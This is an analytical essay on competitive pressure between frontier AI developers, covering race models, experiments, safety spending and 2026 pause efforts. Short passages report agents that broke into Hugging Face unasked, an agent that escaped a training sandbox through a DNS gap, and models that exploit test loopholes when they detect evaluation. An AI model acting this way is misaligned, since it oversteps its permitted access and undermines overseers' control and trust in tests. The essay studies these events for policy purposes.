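2. Safety work uses time or compute that the developer could have spent on getting ahead.
3. If a model causes a catastrophe, the harm falls on everyone, so its developer counts only part of it.
4. Each developer therefore moves faster than all of them would choose if they decided together.

### How well the premises hold

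Being first in AI has so far been less of an advantage than the argument suggests. By late 2026 Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI's models and overtaken its quarterly revenue, and DeepSeek had shown how cheaply a follower can catch up. A lead could become more valuable if AI does most of the research, because the leader could use its better model to pull further ahead. Executives also act on how valuable they expect a lead to be, whether or not they are right. Fear of falling behind Google, for example, helped persuade Microsoft to invest in OpenAI in 2019.

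Some safety work clearly slows a developer down, since a month of testing before a release delays sales by a month. Other safety work, such as training on human feedback, helps sell the product because it teaches a chatbot to follow instructions as well as to refuse dangerous requests. Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that a developer can take compute for safety work from customers rather than from research that makes models more capable. Models would then improve as fast as before, but customers would get less computing. This has a commercial cost too, since developers rely on customers' payments to buy more chips.

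Who bears the harm depends on the kind of failure. If a chatbot gives a bank's customers bad advice, the bank suffers and may switch to another developer, while an epidemic started with a model's help would kill people who have never used it. The developer would suffer in a catastrophe too, so it has some reason to be careful even without rules. In *To regulate or not* (2019), an early model of an AI race, teams that skip safety procedures save money and work faster, but each bears the risk of its own carelessness. Most later models of AI races assume that a disaster hurts every competitor.

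### Two teams that cut their precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) gives the best-known formal version of the argument. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 point if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is "enmity", or how much a team minds losing.

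Suppose there are two teams, μ is 1, and e is 1, which means each team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Neither team knows how capable it is. If both take full precautions, each wins half the time and has an expected score of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to about 60% and its expected score to 0.54. The other team has the same incentive, so both keep cutting until they reach a safety level of 0.5. If one team then cut its safety to 0.4, its expected score would fall from 0.25 to 0.24. At 0.5, each team's expected score is half what it would have been with full precautions, and there is a 50% chance of disaster.

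With n teams, the level at which they stop cutting is

s = μ / (e × n)

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. Lowering safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cost is ε/n, because the team would have won one time in n anyway and its AI is now less safe. The teams stop where the gain equals the cost.

The paper also gives formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies them with μ = 1:

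| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if each team knows its own | Risk if every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row, knowledge makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate, and a team that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. If the technology had a μ of 2, skill would count for more and carelessness for less, and two uninformed teams would take full precautions even at the highest enmity.

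Lower enmity helps because a team loses less when a rival wins. When teams choose equal precautions, a team's expected score is s × [1/n + (1 − e) × (n − 1)/n], where s is the chance of avoiding disaster, n is the number of teams and e is enmity. If e is zero, the score is s, so taking fewer precautions can only lower it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to examine promises to share extraordinary profits. The cloud companies' stakes in AI developers might also lower enmity slightly, since Google would earn something if Anthropic beat it. But Google owns only about 14% of Anthropic, so it would still much rather win.

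The main weakness of Armstrong and colleagues' model is that each team decides only once. Real companies release AI systems every few months, watch what their rivals do, and can change course.

### Three developers, with and without a common rule

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the race between three developers during a dangerous future period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its compute among capability research, safety research and serving customers. The danger rises with the models' capability and the speed at which they improve, and falls as safety researchers learn more. Going slower gives those researchers more time but also means more months with dangerous models in use.

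A catastrophe at any of the three developers destroys all three businesses. If there is no catastrophe, each developer keeps its business and one also wins a commercial prize. Finishing early improves a developer's odds of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it.

| | Compute used for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
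| Each decides alone, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule may delay the end by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

A racing developer accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the hazard, or accumulated risk, by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of developers, r is the monthly rate at which they discount future profits, κ measures how much finishing early improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With Gan's values, the formula gives 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3%. Under a common rule, the figure is only 0.25%, because a delay that applies to every developer doesn't reduce anyone's chance of winning the prize.

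On average, the contest for the prize accounts for most of this difference, but its share depends on the order of the calculation. If Gan first removes the contest, so that speed no longer affects who wins, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. If Gan first makes each developer count all the danger its research creates, instead of a third of it, the chance falls to 33% with the contest still in place, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39% of the total reduction. The average of the two orders is 65%, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe in the race is 25% instead of 75%.

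The 18 months is an assumption, which Gan took, along with the 75% and the number of developers, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing developers put half of their compute into capability research, and chose the value of κ that makes them do so. With that value, a one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. The size of the prize, the speed at which safety researchers learn and the growth of compute are also assumptions or depend on them. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a race, but is not evidence that the contest is that strong. The developers in the model also ignore the revenue they earn along the way, which real companies need to pay for their chips.

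Gan fixes safety research at 5% of each developer's compute, so the model is mainly about the time left for safety work, not its budget. When Gan raises the safety share to 25% at every developer, the chance of catastrophe in the race falls to 54%, but the developers respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75% of their compute. Better safety makes speed less dangerous, so they give up part of the safety gain to go faster. The White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 requires audits but does not limit speed, and in Gan's model it would not slow the race.

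A developer that slows down alone achieves little. If one of the three cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule, the other two slow only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57%.

### When firms hold back without a rule

Firms that can watch each other may slow down without anyone forcing them to. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their pace of development at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and public preparation, rises at a steady rate. There is no risk while both firms stay at or below it. Once the leading firm is above it, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits.

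In a simplified example of how the firms decide, a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profits by 20% a year, while a rival's progress at full speed lowers them by 10%. Safety advances at half that speed. Each firm's profits grow by 10% a year if both race and by 5% if both keep to the pace of safety. The yearly risk of disaster doesn't depend on how far above the threshold the firms are.

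If that risk is below 5% a year, both firms gain from racing, and neither can trust the other to hold back. Between 5% and 10%, both would be better off holding back, but each will race if it expects the other to, so the outcome depends on their expectations. Above 10%, even a firm whose rival always races would gain by slowing down for a while, so permanent racing is no longer stable.

Hidden capabilities make restraint harder in this middle range. If a firm can keep a new model secret for six months, it can race for that long before its rival notices. In the example, it would gain a lead worth three months of full-speed progress and keep it even if the rival then started racing too. Restraint lasts only if this delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who see unreleased models, as METR did at Anthropic, could shorten it.

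Armstrong and colleagues found that information has the opposite effect. In their model, teams can use it only to decide how many precautions to skip. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also use it to catch a rival that breaks an understanding, which seems closer to the situation of companies that compete for years.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that greater danger does not lead firms to hold back. If a rival is about to release a dangerous system anyway, a firm faces the same catastrophe whether it waits or not. However great the harm would be, it doesn't affect the firm's decision, which depends only on the advantage of being first. Tan finds that a greater potential catastrophe even widens the range of cases in which firms go ahead with a project whose expected value is negative.

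The disagreement is mostly about whether waiting reduces the risk. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm's own speed affects the danger and that its rival may slow down in response. Tan assumes that the race is already under way, the rival won't stop, and whoever comes second gets almost nothing. The last assumption fits poorly with the AI market so far, and Tan's argument is more convincing for the final stage of a race between governments that both expect a decisive military advantage. Fudenberg and Koh's result also depends on firms knowing roughly how large the risk is, because executives who think it is 1% a year will race even if it is really 20%.

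### An experiment with 338 people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simulated AI race. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending in each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of play money.

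A winner who had chosen unsafe development risked losing all the money earned in the race. The chance of losing it was the share of rounds in which the winner had made that choice, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen unsafe development in six of nine rounds had a 40% chance of losing the money.

Both of the researchers' preregistered predictions failed. People chose unsafe development about as often with a maximum risk of 90% as with 60%, and their attitude to risk in a separate test did not predict their choices. The researchers then searched the data for other patterns, and the strongest was that people tended to copy their rival. When the two players were level and a participant had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just made one.

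The evidence for the result in the title is weaker. When both players in a pair had just played safe, each step a player was behind was associated with about a third higher odds of an unsafe choice. This was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). When only the participant had just made an unsafe choice, the estimate was that participants who were ahead were slightly more likely to make another. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these patterns don't establish causes.

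Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much competition increased risk-taking compared with working alone. Unsafe choices also paid more in every round, which would have tempted people even without a race. Participants risked only their own winnings, but the argument about AI depends on risks to other people. Their tendency to copy a rival does fit Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, where each firm does what it expects the other to do.

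### Safety that customers pay for

Competition can also increase spending on safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. One example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Such mistakes lose an agency money and damage its reputation, so the agency has an incentive to pay for further training of the model on its own data.

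Tsoy finds that competing businesses spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A business with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals, which benefits that business but not the industry as a whole. With five businesses whose products are partial substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), a small cut in one business's costs is worth 2.3 times as much to that business as to the industry.

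The company that supplies the model may still invest too little in safety, because its safety training helps every customer but it receives only part of the benefit through its fees. If it receives half the benefit, it has half the incentive it should have. A legal minimum standard would raise investment, though a very strict one could make supplying the model unprofitable.

Tsoy's argument covers errors that customers notice and would pay to avoid, and the paper explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. A bank can compare how often two chatbots invent an account rule, but it has no good way to compare how likely two models are to help a terrorist, and it would bear only a tiny part of the harm. Competition could therefore lead a developer to work hard on reliability while neglecting the risk of rare disasters. Some of the work overlaps, because a model that reliably follows instructions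 may also be easier to control, but a developer with a large "safety" budget may be spending most of it on what customers ask for.

### A few rich developers

The cost of frontier models keeps the number of competitors small, which may make restraint easier. In Gan's race model, two developers each put 11% of their compute into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With three developers, the share of compute rises to 50% and the chance of catastrophe to 75%. With four, they rise to 95% and 81%. These results assume that each new developer brings its own compute and that the total danger at a given speed does not depend on the number of developers. In a version where each developer adds to the danger, more competitors do not always make each one faster, but the overall risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

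If there were fewer developers, they could also monitor each other more easily and notice when one broke an agreement. But an agreement between rivals to slow down may violate competition law, which exists partly to stop companies from making deals at their customers' expense. An agreement among American developers would also leave out Chinese developers, who are some months behind and could catch up during a pause.

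Larger budgets also help by paying for more safety research. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its R&D compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic's third-quarter computing bill was nearly $10 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. If half of that went to R&D, as at OpenAI in 2025, and safety work's share stayed at 6%, safety compute would cost about $300 million for the quarter. At that rate, Anthropic would spend more on safety compute in just over four months than it spent on all its computing in 2023.

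A small share of a fast-growing budget can pay for far more safety research than a large share of an earlier, smaller one. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly safety problems grow. Gan's model can't be used to determine this, because in the model, learning about safety depends on the share of compute a developer gives to safety, not the amount. If doubling the number of chips helps safety researchers even when their share stays the same, the model understates what large budgets can buy.

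Gan's paper on allocating compute finds that moving chips from customers to safety research, and doing more of that research early in the dangerous period, could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. This assumes a regulator limits how much service customers lose. The result is within one percentage point of the best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research. But a developer acting alone would lose sales to its rivals, so competition can still prevent the shift even though models would improve just as fast.

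### What developers give to safety

Anthropic's 6% figure covers one week at one company, and Anthropic itself decided what to count as safety work. The figure is also a share of R&D compute only. If R&D takes half of Anthropic's total compute, safety research gets about 3% of the total, less than the 5% that Gan assumes.

Figures for safety staff are equally rough. For the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) asked the business-intelligence firm Glass.ai to count safety workers because the developers would not provide numbers. The firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It found 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3%, according to Mint's reprint of the column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*

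OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the estimate too low but again gave no figures of their own. Anthropic said that safety was part of all its main teams' work and that 119 people was a serious undercount. This may be true, since an engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests might not have "safety" in their job title. But Glass.ai had also counted temporary fellows and people with vague titles, so its estimate could also be too high.

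Published research is easier to count, and *How much of AI labs research is safety* uses a language model to sort the titles of developers' publications into safety and other subjects. It warns against comparing Google DeepMind directly with OpenAI and Anthropic, because the data for DeepMind is a list of research papers, while the data for the other two is the posts they chose to put on their websites. A developer may also publish its safety work but keep its best training methods secret, which would make safety look like a larger share of its research than it is.

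OpenAI made the best-known promise of compute for safety work in July 2023, when it set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the compute the company had secured by then, over four years. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get compute. Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Tan treats the resignations of safety researchers that year as evidence that developers were trading safety for speed.

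Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the amount would soon have been a small share of its compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, so a fifth of the 2023 capacity would have been only about 1% of the later total. The promised amount could have been larger if "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, but its share would still have shrunk as capacity grew.

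The case is fairly strong evidence that safety researchers at OpenAI lost out when chips were scarce, but weaker evidence that competition was the reason. The company also had disputes over its leadership in those months, and its managers may have thought the team's research was less useful than other safety work. Still, OpenAI was trying to serve a fast-growing number of ChatGPT users and stay ahead of Google, and the chips it kept from the team were useful for both.

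### Shorter tests

Reports about testing time link safety work more directly to commercial deadlines. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had rushed its safety tests of GPT-4o, completing them in about a week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI presented the model one day before Google's annual developer conference, so competition probably influenced the timing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that staff and outside testers had only days to examine OpenAI's newest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation.

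Automation may well explain some of the change. A computer can run a set of questions in hours that once took people weeks, and a model that closely resembles its predecessor needs less investigation. But some dangerous abilities appear only when skilled people spend a long time looking for them. Outsiders can't tell from the number of days spent on a test whether it was worse, and developers rarely publish enough detail to compare one year's tests with the next.

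Bengio and colleagues conclude that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often recognise that they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. A developer could double the length of its tests and still miss a dangerous ability that the model shows only in real use. Better testing methods would help more than longer tests, but developing them takes research as well as time.

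Competition also doesn't affect every company equally. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, gives failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). It ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broad set of tests and work with outside testers. This ranking is consistent with the reports of hurried testing, since a company can test more thoroughly than its rivals even if it has cut back. The large differences between companies in the same market suggest that managers have some choice over how much safety work to do.

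According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually dropped their bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026 and began looking for defence work. This is what one would expect if companies find it hard to keep restrictions that drive away customers. But governments also became much keener to buy AI in those years, so some companies might have changed their policies even without rivals.

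Voluntary safety commitments have grown at the same time. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most capable models. A few governments have begun to write some of these measures into law, but most remain voluntary. A published plan doesn't show how much compute or staff a company devotes to carrying it out. In a foreword to the same report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, writes of "significant evidence gaps" in how the world manages these risks.

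To measure crowding out properly, researchers would need several years of data on each developer's safety staff, compute and testing time, which no developer publishes, and an estimate of what each would have spent with less competition. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting difficulty for governments an "evidence dilemma". Governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, but the harm may come first if they wait for firm evidence.

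## September to December 2026: attempts to slow down under commercial pressure

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter that asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI research. They wrote that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter asked only for preparations, but within two months the heads of both companies were talking about slowing down.

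Much of the change came from an accident in July, when agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. In August OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. In this kind of training, a model learns from its successes and failures at tasks. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold after the two weeks ended. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the new security rules caused significant costs and delays, and that extra monitoring added about 20% to the inference compute it covered. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*, Sam Altman said that the whole field would have to agree on safety standards but that OpenAI would act alone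 in the meantime.

By 11 September Altman had also raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rival developers, as Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. OpenAI was then so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A developer with such a shortage gives up less by pausing, because it can use some of the chips freed from training to serve customers.

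### Amodei's three steps

The next day, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

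The essay proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access to its work, much like an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this would need government support, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
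3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China, and work out how to verify it.

Amodei thought that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if it was spent on alignment (making models pursue the goals their developers intend). He did not ask anyone to stop training models. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that researchers could not learn much about the dangers from them.

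Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis expressed support for the proposal, and Altman said OpenAI would let in evaluators too, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But Donald Trump rejected a slowdown and said "whoever wins AI wins". China called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto, and the state-run *Global Times* saw it as an attempt to hold back China's AI through "regulatory monopolies". Amodei had also asked the United States to keep its export controls on chips, so China had some reason to doubt that the plan was only about safety.

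### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads or representatives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the four layers of oversight that they accepted:

- controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training as well as after release
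- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord sets no limit on the speed of development. It isn't a law and contains no penalties, though Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it also names no common auditor or standard way of testing, so each company can choose its own. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

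The accord could still slow a company indirectly. If an auditor found that a model in training was breaking into other computers, the board committee would be expected to have the problem fixed, which could take weeks. But a company that does this carefully loses time to one that doesn't, and the accord does not address that disadvantage. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the text leaves open the possibility that some of the measures may later become law, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*.

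### What OpenAI and Anthropic did

OpenAI had already paused training again by then. On 20 September, one of its agents was working on a search task inside a restricted training environment when it reached a public chatbot through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address-lookup system. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and staff received it three minutes later. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its newest models, and any use of them with tools, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). It abandoned the affected training run. The kill switch failed, according to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, dates the end of the pause to 1 October. ChatGPT and the company's paid services ran as usual throughout.

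Anthropic's main step was to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay became widely known on 30 November, when Amodei (2026) announced it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic wanted more time to protect the model's weights (its parameters, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment, and was not responding to an incident. The company also held back general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse, and promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on more capable ones, except for safety research.

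Anthropic also moved staff to safety and security projects. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that dozens of technical employees had already switched and that more than 100 others were following, including some senior team leaders. The company had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Moving these employees may be a larger sacrifice than the delay, since Anthropic's rivals would gladly hire them.

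Amodei's sequel also outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators at every frontier developer, and let the government block dangerous models, including ones used only inside a company. It would also impose a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly better model could help build its successors. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compared this to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

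### Why six weeks becomes two or three days

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives estimates by the AI Futures Project of how much time these measures would buy. The figures are medians of wide ranges, and they come from the group's own model of AI development:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Putting off one pretraining run by six weeks | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
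| A 14-day wait, kept up for every new model | 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research; 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| A 60- to 90-day wait, starting in January 2027 | 2 months; 3.5–5 months |

The AI Futures Project thinks the estimate of 2–3 days is slightly too low. A small number makes sense, though, because Anthropic postponed one training run and continued the rest of its research. Final training runs accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024. If Anthropic's budget is similar, its researchers could spend the six weeks running experiments, improving existing models and preparing a better training recipe for January.

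The postponed run can also make up some of the lost time. Suppose it would have taken 90 days. If Anthropic's computing power grows fourfold a year, it will have about 17% more after a six-week delay, and if methods become three times as efficient every year, each chip will achieve about 14% more. Together these would shorten the run to about 68 days, so it would finish about 20 days late instead of 42, assuming Anthropic can use the additional chips for it.

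Competition further reduces the effect of a delay at Anthropic. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. If another company builds the first dangerous model, Anthropic's delay postpones it only if that company was relying on Anthropic's methods or outputs. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with the estimate of two or three days, because a company can lose much of its lead in six weeks while the delay makes almost no difference to when dangerous AI arrives.

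A waiting period does more because it applies to every new model and weakens the feedback from AI to AI research. Suppose better models double the speed of research every three months. A developer that must wait two weeks to use each new model then works about 10% more slowly than it would without the wait, and one that must wait 75 days works about 44% more slowly. The faster models improve, the more a wait slows research, so it has the most effect when slowing down would be most useful.

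### Whether a pause stores up a later jump

One objection to pausing is that the developer keeps receiving chips during the pause. When it starts again, it has more of them, so it quickly reaches capabilities it would otherwise have reached gradually. Society might then get less time to adapt to each new model than if there had been no pause.

The equations in Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, make it possible to see how large the jump would be. They cover the same dangerous period as Gan's race model, which takes 18 months at full speed. Compute doubles every six months, so it quadruples during a year's pause. Since research speed rises with the square root of compute, research restarts at twice its former pace. The table works out what follows when a developer pauses capability research for 12 months at the beginning:

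| | No pause | Pause, then full speed | Pause, then the original pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of compute for capability research after the restart | 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Time from restart to the end of the period | 18 months | 11 months | 18 months |
| End of the period | Month 18 | Month 23 | Month 30 |
| Time spent in the upper half of the capability range | 2.9 months | 2.1 months | 2.9 months |

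The objection is therefore partly right. A developer that returns to full speed loses more than half of the year it gained, and it goes through the most dangerous stretch even faster. But it still finishes five months later than it would have without a pause, and it starts with better protection if it spent the year on safety research.

The last column shows how to avoid the jump. Because the developer has four times the compute, it can follow its original path by using one eighth of its compute for capability research instead of half, and use the rest for safety research or customers. No company in a race would choose this on its own. A rule that only orders a pause is therefore badly designed, and a better one would also limit how much compute goes to capability research afterwards.

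Gan assumes that compute grows at the same rate whatever the rule. That is nearly true for a pause of a few weeks, because the companies have already ordered the chips. If governments announced a pause of a year or more, investors might cancel some data centres, and the jump would be smaller. Developers could also use their chips to serve customers and spend the revenue on more chips, which would make the jump larger.

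### Too much control or too little

Some critics think the plan would protect the companies already at the top. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video start-up Argil, argues that leading developers can afford many lawyers and would end up writing the rules. He also says that Amodei worries about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who would control it. The POP RDI; RET; blog post *dario, please!* (2026) describes the plan as an attempt to win an exemption from competition law and to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

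Slowing development at the frontier would normally help followers, because the leader would stop pulling ahead of them. It would protect the leaders only if the law also made them hard to copy, so the proposals on open models and distillation deserve more suspicion than the waiting period does. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws, and companies that follow the rules to remain liable for harm. An incumbent seeking protection would be unlikely to ask for either. Still, Le Pogam's worry about who controls the regulator applies to any such law, even if its author is sincere.

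Other critics think Anthropic is doing far too little. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the signatories accuse Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. They include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The Center counted over 1,000 signatures by 24 November. Both safety researchers and people who want AI to develop faster signed, so it is hard to tell from the number of signatures what the signatories want Anthropic to do instead.

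The organisers also point to February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Its safety policy had said since 2023 that it would stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes the company's later argument that a pause by one developer would only "change who the front-runner is". In Gan's race model, one developer's restraint does achieve much less than a common rule. But dropping the commitments also removed the only promise that could have bound Anthropic when slowing down was expensive.

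Anthropic's share offering made such moments more likely. In September, Karpf (2026) observed in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was very concerned about the race but not concerned enough to delay the offering. The shares began trading on 19 November, the day after the Center's statement. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Anthropic had already disclosed the training delay in its prospectus of 26 October, among the risks to investors. Anthropic warned in the prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress compared with competitors. Eleven days after the listing, Amodei presented the same delay as an example to the industry.

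Tech Trenches adds that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when the new run starts. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 in the same months that the two essays came out. Its shares rose about 7% on the day the second essay came out, although index funds had to buy them that day anyway.

A false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits, so the delay itself is probably real. Anthropic also says it held back its Mythos model from February to June and lost much of a several-month lead as a result. It has therefore voluntarily accepted some commercial losses for safety. But it can also stop accepting them, and as a listed company it now has shareholders who may ask it to.

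The evaluators could make the promises easier to check, but Karpf notes that bank supervisors, whom Amodei took as the model, are backed by the threat of government penalties, which METR lacks. Mowshowitz, discussing the November essay, adds that evaluators have so far had less access than employees, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets.

### Counting chips

A government that wanted to enforce a limit would need something it could measure. Nathan Lambert argues on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier of AI capability. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why chips are easier to measure and control. Large training runs need so many chips and so much electricity that they are hard to hide. A seller or cloud company can deny someone access to chips, which it cannot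 do with an idea that is already public. Officials can count chips, and only a few companies design and make the most advanced ones.

A regulator could also check the computing use a developer reports against its cloud providers' bills, because a few hyperscalers own most of the world's AI chips, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use. The regulator would have to take into account that Google, Amazon and Microsoft own shares in these developers and profit when they use more computing power. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle own many of the chips but did not sign the White House accord.

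How far chip records would help depends on the rule. Gan lists what an inspector would have to observe in each case:

- For a complete pause, that no chips are training or improving models.
- For minimum shares of compute for customers and safety, how the developer classifies its work. A study of how models follow instructions could count as either safety or capability research.
- For a waiting period like Amodei's, which model the researchers are using. The number of chips doesn't show this, so someone would need access to the developer's internal records.
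- For a limit on risk, the risk itself, which outside assessors would have to judge.

This is a practical argument for the AI Futures Project's preference, a cap on the compute used for AI research. Inspectors could check compliance with a cap more easily than a developer's judgement that a model is safe. But the cap would need regular tightening. If methods become three times as efficient each year, in two years a developer will need only one ninth of the compute to do what it does now, and an unchanged cap would allow nine times as much progress per run.

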